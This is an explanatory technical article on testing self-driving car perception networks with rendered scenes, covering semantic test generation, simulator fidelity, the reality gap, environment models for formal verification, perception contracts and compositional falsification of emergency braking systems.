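# Testing self-driving perception with rendered scenes: semantic test generation, fidelity and the problem of modelling the environment

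## How a perception network is tested with rendered scenes

A self-driving car detects what is around it with a perception network, a neural network that turns data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or radar into objects, lanes or other facts about the scene. The car's planning software uses this output to decide when to brake and steer, so the car may hit an obstacle that the network misses. Developers test these networks on public roads, test tracks, recordings and synthetic scenes. For a synthetic test, they write a description of a scene, and software called a renderer turns it into the sensor data a vehicle would receive. They can then change the description, for example by moving a car, adding fog or lowering the sun, and observe how the network's output changes.

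### Why road mileage alone cannot supply the evidence

Testing a self-driving car by counting crashes on real roads requires a great deal of driving, although it seems more direct than using rendered scenes. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Let R be the probability that a vehicle completes a mile without a fatal failure. After n miles with no such failure, a tester can claim reliability R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, so the claim needs n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles. American traffic in 2013 produced 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet, because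 the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths.

The 400-year estimate depends on the size of the fleet. In December 2025, a contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a safety engineers' mailing list pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years, but agreed that relying on mileage alone takes a long time. Less severe outcomes also need less driving. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a few million failure-free miles would be enough for injuries and crashes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes two other difficulties, which larger fleets do not remove. A change to the software can require new evidence, and road testing exposes other people to the failures that testers are looking for. Testers on a public road also cannot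 create a particular scene on demand and repeat it.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a camera-based network will detect a car that has stopped in its lane at dusk. The steps are the same as in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology study that tested the detection of a stop sign in scenes rendered with the open-source driving simulator CARLA.

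The developer first chooses semantic features, which are properties of the scene that a person would name. For the stopped car these might be its distance, its colour, whether its lights are on, the height of the sun and the amount of water on the road. The semantic feature space contains every combination of values of these features, and each point in it describes one scene to render. The range of values should follow from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer declares the driving system fit. A shuttle that runs only in full daylight, for example, needs no dusk scenes. In their first set of experiments, Vassilev and colleagues varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's compass direction and its height above the horizon, at three levels each, and combined these with four degrees of occlusion of the sign. That gives 3⁵ × 4 =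 972 scenes. Ten levels for each of those five features would have given 400,000, so developers search large spaces instead of testing every scene in them.

The tester next sets up the scene. *LGSVL Simulator* (Rong, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator built at LG Electronics in which a short Python script places the vehicles and pedestrians and sets the weather and time of day. The simulated physics is deterministic, so the same script produces the same scene again and a developer can rerun a failed test after a repair. The tester also specifies where each sensor sits on the vehicle, how often it delivers data and, for a lidar, how many beams it has. The renderer uses the scene and these settings to compute what the camera would have recorded.

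The tester then freezes the network or whole driving system being tested and runs it on the images. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses "freezing" to mean fixing the weights, preprocessing and inference settings. Vassilev and colleagues ran five publicly available object detectors on each scene and averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present. Their results therefore describe a group of general-purpose detectors, not any manufacturer's own perception software.

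The correct answer needs no human inspection, since the developer wrote it into the scene: one car, in this lane, 40 metres ahead. A program compares the network's output with that label. To turn the comparison into a verdict, the developer also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. The NIST study derived one from the distance a vehicle needs to stop. With speed s in kilometres per hour, reaction time r in seconds and road friction f, the stopping distance in metres is

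sd = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

where the first term is the distance covered before the brakes act and the second is the braking distance. At 30 miles per hour on dry asphalt the study set this at 25.55 metres. A scene passed if the average confidence reached 0.75 before the vehicle came that close to the sign, and stayed at or above 0.75 afterwards.

In clear weather, with the sign in full view, the detectors passed easily. One failure occurred in a scene the study describes as dusk-like, with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, full cloud, maximum rain, fairly dense fog and a tree covering part of the sign. Average confidence was about 0.70 when the vehicle reached the stopping distance. It rose above the threshold at 19.55 metres, dropped again, and stayed above it only from about 8 metres. Engineers call a case in which the system violates its specification a counterexample.

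This scene does not show that dusk caused the failure, because four other things were wrong with it. The 972-scene grid is better evidence, and in it low sun and fog hurt the network's performance most. The pass rule is also too lenient on wet roads. By the study's own formula, a wet road with a friction of 0.25 lengthens the stopping distance to 50.72 metres, yet the researchers used the dry-road figure for every scene, including those with heavy rain. A rainy scene in which confidence reached 0.75 at 30 metres would have counted as a pass although the car could not have stopped in time. Each pass also covers only the scene that the developer rendered. A proof about all scenes would need formal models of the system and its environment as well as the specification.

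### Semantic features, pixels and labels

An older way to test a neural network is to alter the pixels of an image directly. The tester takes a photograph x, adds a small disturbance δ that changes no pixel value by more than a bound ε, and checks whether the network's output for x + δ differs from its output for x. The correct output stays the same because the scene has not changed. A colour image of 704 by 1,280 pixels holds about 2.7 million numbers, and δ can change each one independently, but most such changes correspond to nothing that happens on a road.

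In a semantic test, the tester changes s, a list of five or six scene features, and the network receives g(s), the image that the renderer g produces from them. Bringing the stopped car 10 metres closer alters thousands of pixels together, as perspective requires, and also changes the correct answer. Lowering the sun alters nearly every pixel but leaves the correct answer the same. When the network fails, the developer learns which conditions are involved, for instance that detection breaks down for dark cars beyond 35 metres when the sun is low. The quality of the renderer limits the quality of the test, whereas a pixel test can start from a real photograph.

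Deliberate tampering can also be a semantic feature if it is part of the scene. Vassilev and colleagues altered the colour, contrast and texture of the stop sign, then rendered it in bright, clear weather. Average confidence fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres and was only 0.40 at the stopping distance. Because the changes were on the sign's surface, they grew and shifted in the image as the vehicle approached, as paint on a real sign would.

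Another advantage of rendered images over road footage is that they come with labels. Someone has to annotate recorded video, usually by hand with some automated help, and Rong and colleagues describe that work as slow, costly and error-prone. Some labels, such as the motion of every pixel between two frames, are nearly impossible to produce reliably by hand. A simulator already holds the position, shape and speed of each object, and LGSVL has virtual sensors that output three-dimensional boxes, depth, and the object class of each pixel alongside the camera image. Large synthetic datasets are also labelled from simulator data. The pipeline behind *RealDriveSim* (2025) simulates traffic, renders it and generates the labels automatically, and it produced 82 sequences set at dusk. Even with exact labels, the tester has to make some decisions. If a tree hides nine tenths of the stopped car, the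 simulator can report the fraction hidden, but the tester has to decide whether missing that car counts as an error.

### Four families of renderer

The most widely used renderers come from video games. CARLA runs on the Unreal engine and LGSVL on Unity. Lambertenghi and colleagues found CARLA in 45 of the 235 studies they reviewed, more than any other simulator. Artists model the roads, buildings and vehicles as surfaces with colours and textures, and the engine calculates how they look under a given sun and sky. The tester controls every feature of the scene and can place a stopped car on a road at dusk with a few lines of code. However, the images tend to look like a video game, and the scenes can include only cars and streets that somebody has modelled.

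Physically based sensor simulation models how light, laser pulses or radio waves travel through the air, reflect off materials and become a signal in the sensor. Lidar is the most studied, with 14 of the 28 studies of sensor physics in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review. The models cover effects such as the weakening of a pulse in bad weather, the reflectance of a surface, and points missing from the returned cloud. Researchers calibrate the models or check them against real measurements. For the car at dusk, a physically based camera model would aim to reproduce the sensor's noise in low light, which a game engine may leave out.

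Neural reconstruction fits a three-dimensional representation of a scene to sensor data from a recorded drive, and software can then render the scene from new viewpoints. The results can look photographic because they come from real footage. But according to the technical report *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), whose publisher develops both reconstructed and generated simulators, reconstructions work less well outside the corridor that the recording vehicle drove, with new objects, and under conditions very different from the original ones.

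In the fourth family, a generative model produces the video. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes a world model, which is a learned model that predicts future sensor data from past data and actions. NVIDIA trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving. A text prompt sets the weather, light and time of day, and a schematic drawing of lane lines and boxes sets the positions of the road and the other vehicles. NVIDIA says the model can produce storms, or a mattress on a car roof, without anyone modelling them. The labels are less reliable than in the other families. In a game engine, the image and the label come from the same geometry, but a video generator may not follow the boxes exactly, which makes the label wrong.

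Developers also combine the families. *NeuralSRender* (2026) passes frames from CARLA through a video generator to make them look real. A detector trained on the converted frames had an average precision of 40.6 on real photographs, against 35.1 for one trained on the raw CARLA frames. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true box by at least half. When the generator received only the depth of each scene as guidance, the score fell to 30.9, below that of the raw frames. These results are about training, and they don't show whether a test on converted frames would give the same result as a test on the road.

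### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the system's outputs do not affect the inputs it receives next. In the NIST experiments, for example, the simulated vehicle drove towards the sign at a constant 30 miles per hour whatever the detectors reported. In a closed-loop test, the system drives the vehicle. The planner brakes or continues depending on whether the system detects a stopped car, the simulator moves the vehicle accordingly, and the renderer produces the next image from the new position. A late detection can therefore change later images, for example by causing a hard swerve that turns the camera away from the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which the two kinds of test gave different results about which inputs cause failures.

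A fault in one component, such as the perception network, is a separate event from a failure of the vehicle. A network may miss a stopped car in one frame at 80 metres and find it in the next, with no effect on the drive. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a milder case, in which a driving model trained on real images was run on neurally rendered ones. The model became less accurate at marking out vehicles, walkways and drivable road, but according to the paper this did not appear to affect the cues it needed for planning. A vehicle can also hit a car that the network detected correctly at 30 metres, because the road is wet or the planner reacts late.

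Simulators let developers separate these cases. Rong and colleagues describe feeding a planner the true boxes from the simulator, which assumes perfect perception. If the vehicle stops safely with the true boxes but crashes with the network's output, the fault lies in the network or in how the planner handles the network's errors. If it crashes with both, better perception will not prevent the crash.

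### The reality gap and the two errors it causes

The reality gap is the difference between what testers observe in simulation and what they observe in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish it from fidelity and realism, two terms often confused with it. Fidelity is how accurately a simulation reproduces stated properties of the real thing, such as the brightness of a car's paint or the braking of the vehicle. Realism is a looser term for resemblance. A rendered dusk can look convincing to a person and still have low fidelity in the sensor noise that affects the network.

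The gap between simulation and reality can make a test result wrong in two ways. False confidence arises when the simulation is easier than reality and does not expose a failure that the real system has. For example, the rendered dusk might be so clean that the network finds the stopped car in simulation but misses it on the road. A false alarm is a failure that occurs in simulation but not in reality. If the renderer omits the glint of a real car's rear reflectors, the network may miss a vehicle that it would have detected on the road, and engineers may spend weeks trying to fix the network when the fault is in the simulator.

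A test can tolerate a larger gap between simulation and reality when its result is further from the pass mark. In the dusk-like NIST scene, the detectors reached 0.70 where they needed 0.75, so a small error in the rendered light could plausibly have reversed the result. The same error would make no difference in a clear scene where confidence is high long before the stopping distance. A developer worried about false confidence can raise the pass mark, but this produces more false alarms, and Lambertenghi and colleagues ask researchers to report both rates. Measuring those rates requires running the same scenes in simulation and on a real road. Vassilev and colleagues made a limited number of drives with a physical vehicle, and perception degraded as the simulation had led them to expect. This supports their general finding about difficult conditions, but it does not establish that the real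 detectors would have failed in the same scenes or at the same distance from the sign.

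## Why proofs need a model of the environment and why that model is hard to get

The NIST experiments found a scene in which the detectors did not report a stop sign in time. A proof that the detectors never fail would have to cover every scene the vehicle can meet, so someone would first have to specify those scenes. In formal verification, the branch of computer science that produces proofs about hardware and software, this specification is called the environment model. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016, revised 2017 and 2020), by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry of the University of California, Berkeley, lists modelling the environment as the first of five obstacles to proofs about systems that learn.

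A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, needs a model of the system S, a model of the environment E and a specification Φ. It determines whether S satisfies Φ when S runs in E. The verifier usually returns a counterexample if S violates Φ, and some verifiers also return a certificate of correctness if S satisfies it. In the Berkeley group's running example, an emergency braking system that relies on a camera, S contains the perception network, the brake controller and the vehicle. E contains other vehicles, pedestrians, objects on the road and even the person in the driver's seat.

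Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, wrote the specification for this brake as G(dist(ego vehicle, object) > Δ), where G means "at every moment", the ego vehicle is the car under test and Δ is the minimum safe distance. He specified the whole vehicle's behaviour because a minimum distance is easy to define, while nobody knows how to define "a car" exactly in terms of pixels. But the network receives images, so the environment model also has to connect each arrangement of vehicles to the images that a camera could record of it before a proof is possible.

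### Variables that nobody has listed

Engineers have long verified device drivers and cache-coherence protocols (the rules that keep several processors' copies of the same data consistent). Both have a well-defined interface with their environment. A protocol's designers, for example, list every message that a processor can receive, and the environment can affect the protocol only through those messages. Seshia and colleagues contrasted this with a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible to define all the variables that matter, let alone all the ways they can change.

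An unlisted variable causes more trouble than a listed variable whose value is unknown. A developer who does not know how thick the fog will be can model every thickness up to some limit. But if nobody has thought of dirt on the lens, the renderer draws every image through a clean lens, and the proof depends on an assumption that nobody chose to make. The NIST grid had no entry for glare from oncoming headlights, or for a lorry carrying a stop sign to a building site. A developer can add these two, but cannot tell when the list is complete.

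Narrowing the operational design domain shortens the list of road users to model, since a shuttle on a fenced route meets fewer kinds. But according to the 2020 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, designers who know which road users will be present still know very little about how they will behave. The Berkeley group had built models of human drivers from driving-simulator experiments, and it warned that such models depend on the quality of the data and the features the modeller chose. It also called modelling a sensor such as lidar a major technical challenge in itself.

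### Why a broader model produces useless failure reports

When engineers do not know exactly how an environment behaves, they usually use a model that allows more behaviours than can really occur, which is called over-approximation. If the system is safe under every behaviour in the model, it is also safe under the real ones, so the proof holds even though the model is inexact. This works well for protocols, but a driving model broad enough to be certain to include every real behaviour also includes behaviour that no driver or software could handle.

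Suppose two cars approach each other, each at 50 km/h, and the model allows the oncoming car to cross the centre line at any moment. If it crosses when the cars are 20 metres apart, they meet 0.72 seconds later. The verifier will report this as a failure of every possible controller, even one with perfect perception, and will do so for every oncoming car on every road. Seshia and colleagues concluded that such a model would produce too many spurious bug reports for verification to be useful in practice.

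The engineer can remove these reports by assuming that oncoming cars stay in their lane. But some real drivers do drift across the line, and the proof then no longer covers them. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Briand and Isasi Parache, 2021) examines this trade-off with software that learns environment assumptions. An assumption is sound if the system meets its specification whenever the assumption holds, and it is more informative the fewer safe situations it excludes. The method can prioritize either quality, and on an industrial model it learned assumptions close enough to the engineers' own to have practical value. But these assumptions were arithmetic conditions on signals and numbers, and a camera image has no short list of meaningful inputs that such conditions could use.

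As a compromise, the developer can estimate from data how often oncoming cars swerve, and allow any behaviour only where no reliable estimate exists. But these estimates are uncertain. If recordings of 10,000 oncoming cars contain no swerve, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and a city's traffic produces 10,000 such encounters very quickly. The Berkeley group therefore wanted the model to represent the uncertainty in these estimates, and pointed to convex Markov decision processes, models of step-by-step change in which each transition has a set of possible probabilities instead of a single value.

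### Assumptions that a car can check while driving

The Berkeley group did not expect anyone to complete the list of variables, so it proposed starting from the system and deriving an assumption A about the environment that is sufficient for safety, meaning that Φ holds whenever A does. Ideally A is as weak as possible, so that it excludes few situations. The car must also be able to check A while driving and react when A no longer holds, for example by handing control to a simpler, verified backup. For a vehicle that has to keep a minimum distance from other objects, the 2017 version suggested monitoring the state of traffic lights, the number and speed of nearby vehicles, and their drivers' estimated intentions.

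This replaces predicting the environment with observing it, using sensors that may themselves be failing. Some assumptions are easy to check. A car can measure its own speed, get its position from satellite navigation, calculate the height of the sun from its position and the time, and detect rain with a sensor in the windscreen. None of these checks depends on the perception network, so the developer can enforce a rule such as "no automated driving when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon". Road friction is harder to check because the car gets a good measurement only when the tyres start to slip, and by then it may already be braking for an obstacle.

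For the car that has stopped in its lane, the crucial assumption is that the network misses no vehicle within the stopping distance. When the network does miss one, its output is the same as on an empty road, so a monitor that reads only this output cannot detect the error. A second sensor helps if it fails under different conditions. For example, a radar echo with no matching camera detection is a good reason to slow down. But the assumption then becomes that the camera and radar never miss the same vehicle, which the car cannot check either.

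A single monitor for all the assumptions behind a proof is hard to build, so *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) splits the assumptions into parts that a car can monitor, such as the condition that at least one of several redundant sensors works. It proves that the chance of the system being safe although its assumptions have failed is at most e₁ + e₂, where the two terms measure how loosely failures of the model and of the assumption are tied to real danger. If the sum is small, broken assumptions usually coincide with danger, so engineers should take alarms about them seriously. The theorem does not limit the chance of a crash while every monitor reports normal conditions, which is the concern for a car with a blind spot.

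*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) faces the same difficulty. It separates the camera and its network from the rest of the vehicle, and a program computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the vehicle is safe. Finishing the proof would require showing that the camera and network always meet this assumption. The paper calls that infeasible, because the network is complex and nobody can model the sensor and the random conditions around it mathematically. Instead, the vehicle monitors the sequence of outputs while it runs and treats any sequence that does not guarantee safety as an error. This suits lane keeping, where the car's true position follows from its starting point and steering, so implausible outputs can be detected, but it does not suit the stopped car, because the vehicle's past actions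 do not determine whether there is an obstacle ahead.

The Berkeley group's other answer was to learn E from data, before deployment and on the road. Data can show how often listed events occur, but a learned model still describes each scene with the features that someone chose to record. The data also come from past driving around human drivers, and people may behave differently around a self-driving car. By 2020 the group had extracted monitorable assumptions only in "very simple cases", and it described turning assumptions into monitors as a largely unsolved problem.

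### How much passed tests show when the model is imperfect

An incomplete environment model still supports some conclusions about the road, and a short calculation shows how strong they can be. The bound below is an illustration with assumed figures, not a published result. Pick a scene at random from those that the vehicle will meet. Four quantities limit the chance that the system fails in it:

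- u is the share of real scenes that the model cannot express, such as those with a dirty lens.
- f is the failure rate on rendered scenes that the developer samples from the model.
- d is the total variation distance between the real and modelled frequencies of the scenes that the model can express. It equals the largest difference between the two probabilities for any set of scenes.
- r is the chance that the system fails on the real image of a scene but passes on its rendering.

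Assume the worst about the scenes that the model cannot express, and count them all as failures. They contribute u. Among the remaining scenes, those whose renderings cause a failure have probability f in the model, so they have probability at most f + d in reality. Scenes that fail on the road although their renderings pass add at most r. Hence

real failure rate ≤ u + (1 − u)(f + d + r)

If a developer renders 3,000 independent scenes and observes no failure, the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for failure-free miles gives 95% confidence that f is at most 0.1%, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 95%. With u = 0.5%, d = 1% and r = 0.5%, the bound is 0.5% + 0.995 × 1.6%, or about 2.1%. Three million scenes without a failure would reduce the limit on f to 0.0001%, but the bound only to 2.0%. Halving d with the original 3,000 scenes would reduce the bound to 1.6%.

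The true rate may be far below the bound, but lowering the bound requires data from real roads. About 600 random real scenes would support the figure for u, if the model can express all of them. Estimating d takes far more data. With k kinds of scene and n independent recordings, the average total variation error in the estimated frequencies is at most ½√(k/n). By this formula, about 2.4 million recordings are enough to keep the average error to 1% for the 972 scenes of the NIST grid, and a billion are enough for a grid of 400,000 scenes. A developer can avoid estimating d by rendering scenes copied from a random sample of real drives, but then each test needs its own recording. Measuring r requires real and rendered images of the same scenes.

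A failure rate of 2.1% per scene is also a very weak claim, even though most perception failures do not cause a crash. To claim fewer than one failure in a million scenes, a developer would have to show that u, d and r are each below one in a million. Deliberately searching for failures does not help with f, because the formula assumes scenes drawn at random from the model.

A proof gives a stronger guarantee than sampling because it shows that the system passes on the rendering of every scene in the model. How often each scene occurs no longer matters, so both f and d drop out, and the bound becomes u + (1 − u)r, or about 1.0% with the same figures. The remaining bound depends on whether the model can express the scenes found on the road and whether its images are close enough to those of a real camera.

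### Proofs that calculate the image from geometry

The most direct way to include a camera in a proof is to calculate its image. In the simplest camera model, a point at sideways distance X and forward distance Z appears at horizontal position c·X/Z in the image, where c is the focal length in pixels. With c = 1,000, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 45 pixels at 40 metres and 60 pixels at 30 metres. If the model also fixes the colour of every surface, a verifier can work out which images the network could receive from a range of positions, which commands would follow, and where the vehicle would go next. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* describes one study that aimed to verify a camera-based vehicle's path through a given three-dimensional scene. The study grouped the inputs into regions that lead to the same control action.

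Such a proof covers the scene the modeller described and assumes that the formula gives the true image. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, objected that such an exact mapping often does not exist in complicated real settings. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, also considered the approach limited to highly structured places, such as a marked lane or a runway. A painted line can be described by a formula because its width and colour are standard, but nobody has a formula for the appearance of an irregular, moving object such as a cyclist in a flapping raincoat.

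### Generative networks in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the formula with a network that learned from examples. They studied a control network that keeps an aircraft on the runway as it taxis at 5 metres per second. The aircraft's state is its distance from the centreline and its heading error. The researchers collected 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator and trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training pictures. The generator takes the two state variables and two random numbers, which represent other variation such as the visibility of a centreline dash, and produces a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. The researchers fed this image directly into the control network, so the combined network had four inputs instead of 128, few enough for existing verifiers.

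The verifier divides the possible states into small cells. For each cell, it computes the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could choose for any image from the generator, and uses these to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. It then works backwards from the states off the runway and marks each cell from which the aircraft might reach them. The calculation overstates what the aircraft can reach, so a marked cell may still be safe, but an unmarked one is safe for every image the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove that, for these images, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to its centre within a few seconds.

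A bad generator can make the proof easier, because the controller has less variation to handle when the images vary less. One of the simplified generators that Katz and colleagues tried showed signs of producing too little variety, so they calculated the distance from each training picture to the nearest image the generator can produce. This shows how well the generator covers the training pictures, but not how well those pictures cover a real runway. All of them came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway.

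Cai, Fan and Bak applied the method to emergency braking because they too knew of no way to model mathematically which images are possible from a given state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the benchmark. A car approaches one stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away, at up to 30 metres per second. Its camera images come from the CARLA simulator and are 32 by 32 pixels. Cai and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images, they could neither prove safety nor find a failure in 38% of the cells.

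The generator's random inputs cause part of this difficulty. They have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range of them corresponds to real variation, and a wide range can make the computed set of outcomes grow very large. Geng and colleagues removed these inputs by using a deterministic world model, which produces exactly one 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image for each state. They trained it to match the camera's images and to make the controller choose the same action as it would on the original image. They tested it on three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on a car braking behind a stopped vehicle. The car started 6 to 8 metres away at 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and had to avoid contact for two seconds and finish within 3.5 metres of the vehicle. With brake strength and base deceleration also varying, the best method left 56% of the starting conditions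 undecided after 800 seconds of computing. For the pole, it left 8% undecided.

With one image per state, the light and weather never change, which makes the proof easier but increases u in the bound. The training method also affects what the proof covers. When Geng and colleagues gave the controller's actions a very large weight, the images became about 3 to 11 times less accurate, yet the simulated paths still matched well. The model had adapted to that controller instead of to the camera, so a developer who retrained the controller could not rely on it. The first version of the paper used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to extend the results to the original system. It compared paths with the real and the modelled camera and derived an error margin that new paths stay within with a chosen probability. However, the "real" systems were themselves simulations, and in the retitled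 revision the certificates hold only for the modelled camera. The revision leaves the transfer to a real system for future work.

Akinwande and colleagues restored the variation but tied it to physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so that an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. They first applied their verification procedure to the grey images and generator of Cai and colleagues. It took 1,043 GPU hours to settle all 10,000 cells, of which 6,536 were safe and 3,464 contained a failure. Few of these failures can be blamed on perception, because in about 32% of the starting states the car is too close to the obstacle to stop, even with a perfect detector. The benchmark sets full braking at 7.93 m/s², so a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/15.86 metres to stop.

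For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used their own world model, and after 550 hours 4,677 cells were safe, 3,498 contained a failure and 1,825 remained undecided. To get these results, they had to replace the benchmark's perception network with a smaller one, whose distance estimates are off by 0.384 metres on average. The original's average error is only 0.166 metres, but it has about 18 times as many parameters. In ten hours the procedure verified 120 cells with the small network and 10 with the original, so the more accurate network, which a developer would prefer to use, is harder to prove safe. Each colour image contains about 3,000 numbers, compared with millions in a full-size camera image. The researchers trained and evaluated their world model on simulated frames, and they state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces.

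### Perception contracts

A perception contract allows a safety proof without a model of images. For each true state, it specifies a set of outputs that the perception network may return. It might require that when a car is 1 metre left of the lane centre, the network returns a value between 0.8 and 1.2 metres. The proof then shows that the vehicle stays safe whichever of these outputs it receives. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes earlier work that built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for instance, that a car does not leave its lane.

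The lane-keeping case involved a straight lane and three state variables. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extended the method to an aircraft landing on a runway, with 6 variables, and a drone flying through a series of gates, with 12. Its algorithm adjusts the contract using data and the safety requirement, and establishes the states and conditions under which the vehicle is safe. It can also find conditions that may break the guarantee, such as a sun low on the horizon, which is useful to an engineer even when no proof succeeds.

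Whether the network keeps to the contract remains unproven. Its outputs depend on the environment in complicated ways, so researchers check this on samples of inputs and outputs. This replaces the question of which images can occur with an error rate that they can measure, but even if the rate is low, the chance of an error grows over a drive. Suppose 3,000 independent images reveal no violation, which means the rate is at most 0.1% per image at 95% confidence. A run in the braking benchmark has 238 steps, so the chance of at least one violation during it could be as high as 24%. One violation may do no harm, but the proof no longer applies to that run. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* similarly criticizes existing models of perception because some lack proofs of soundness and others have probabilistic guarantees that do not carry over to the safety of the whole system.

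The sample also has to come from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, since a contract that holds at noon may fail at dusk. According to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, guarantees of this type depend on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a single known distribution, which limit their validity in diverse conditions. The paper proposes using models whose probabilities are ranges instead of single values, and checking them before deployment and during operation.

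## Simulator experiments on a few scene features: the emergency-braking study

Falsification is the search for a case in which a system fails, and developers can use it even when they cannot prove that the system is safe. It needs a renderer and a specification but no complete model of the road, because one counterexample is enough to show that the simulated system violates its specification. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) applied falsification to an emergency brake that relies on a camera and a neural network in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. In 2019 Dreossi and colleagues published a longer journal version with a second braking system.

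There are too many possible inputs to test them all. Whether the brake works depends on the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle and the camera image, and there are 256^1,800,000 different colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Testing the network alone reveals some of its errors, but not which of them cause a crash. Crashes show up in tests of the whole vehicle, but each test takes a full simulated drive. Compositional falsification splits the work between two programs. One analyses the vehicle with a simple stand-in for the network, the other analyses the network without the vehicle, and each uses the other's results to narrow its search.

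### Three numbers that describe a picture

Every picture in this study shows a single car on the same two-lane desert road. The semantic feature space is the cube A = [0,1]³, so each point has three coordinates between 0 and 1. The first coordinate, a₁, sets the car's sideways position on the road, a₂ sets its distance from the camera, and a₃ sets the brightness of the picture. A concretization function γ turns each point into a picture. For example, γ(0, 0, 0) is a dark picture with the car close by on the left, and γ(1, 1, 1) is a bright one with the car far away on the right. An abstraction function α maps a picture back to its coordinates.

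*Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) describes how the group's generator makes such pictures. The generator places a car on a road background. As the distance coordinate grows, it shrinks the car and moves it towards the vanishing point, where the sides of the road appear to meet. It then adjusts properties such as brightness and contrast. A darker picture therefore does not reproduce a scene at dusk, in which headlights, shadows and sensor noise would also change.

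The vehicle simulation needs the distance in metres, so Dreossi and colleagues defined by hand how it relates to a₂. Their examples pair a₂ values of 0.2, 0.225 and 0.28 with distances of 40, 45 and 56 metres, which fits the formula distance = 200·a₂. If the generator draws the car smaller than a real camera would show it at 40 metres, the test may produce a false alarm.

### The no-collision rule as a score

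The researchers wrote their specification in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about quantities that change over time. For the first brake, the rule is

G(¬(dist(t) ≤ 0))

where G again means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", and dist(t) is the distance to the obstacle at time t.

A simulated drive either satisfies this rule or violates it, but a search works better with a number that shows how close the drive came to a violation. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, explained how to calculate such a number, the robustness value ρ. A condition of the form x ≥ 0 scores x. "Not" reverses the sign of a score, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "always" takes the lowest score over time. The condition dist(t) ≤ 0 is the same as −dist(t) ≥ 0, so it scores −dist(t). The "not" changes this to dist(t), and G takes the minimum:

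ρ = the smallest value of dist(t) during the drive

A car that stops 8 metres short of the obstacle therefore scores 8. Donzé and colleagues proved that a drive satisfies the rule if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. Of two safe drives, the one with the lower score came closer to a collision, so a program can search for a crash by trying inputs that reduce the score. The definition remains standard, and *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it to state falsification as a minimization problem.

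### Perfect perception and always-wrong perception

The first braking system is part of a car model with a four-speed automatic gearbox, built in Simulink, an engineering simulation program. Radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 metres away. Beyond that, the system relies on a network that detects cars in the camera's picture. When the network detects one, the system enters a warning mode, in which the driver should brake. If the driver does not react, the system brakes automatically, and if it determines that a crash is unavoidable, it brakes fully to reduce the damage. In the experiments, the car started at up to 40 mph, with a stationary vehicle up to 60 metres ahead.

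Dreossi and colleagues first replaced the network with an imaginary one that is always right. Breach, a program that tests simulated systems against rules in signal temporal logic, ran the model from many starting speeds and distances and classified each start as safe or unsafe. The researchers then repeated the analysis with an imaginary network that is always wrong and never reports the stationary vehicle. Neither analysis required pictures, so Breach had to search only over speed and distance.

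U⁺ is the set of starts that are safe with perfect perception, and U⁻ is the set that are safe even when perception is always wrong. The paper calls the starts in U⁺ but not in U⁻ the region of uncertainty. Perception can change the outcome only in this region, because a start outside U⁺ ends in a crash however well the network works, and a start in U⁻ is safe even if the network never detects the vehicle. The researchers therefore needed to test pictures only for starts in this region.

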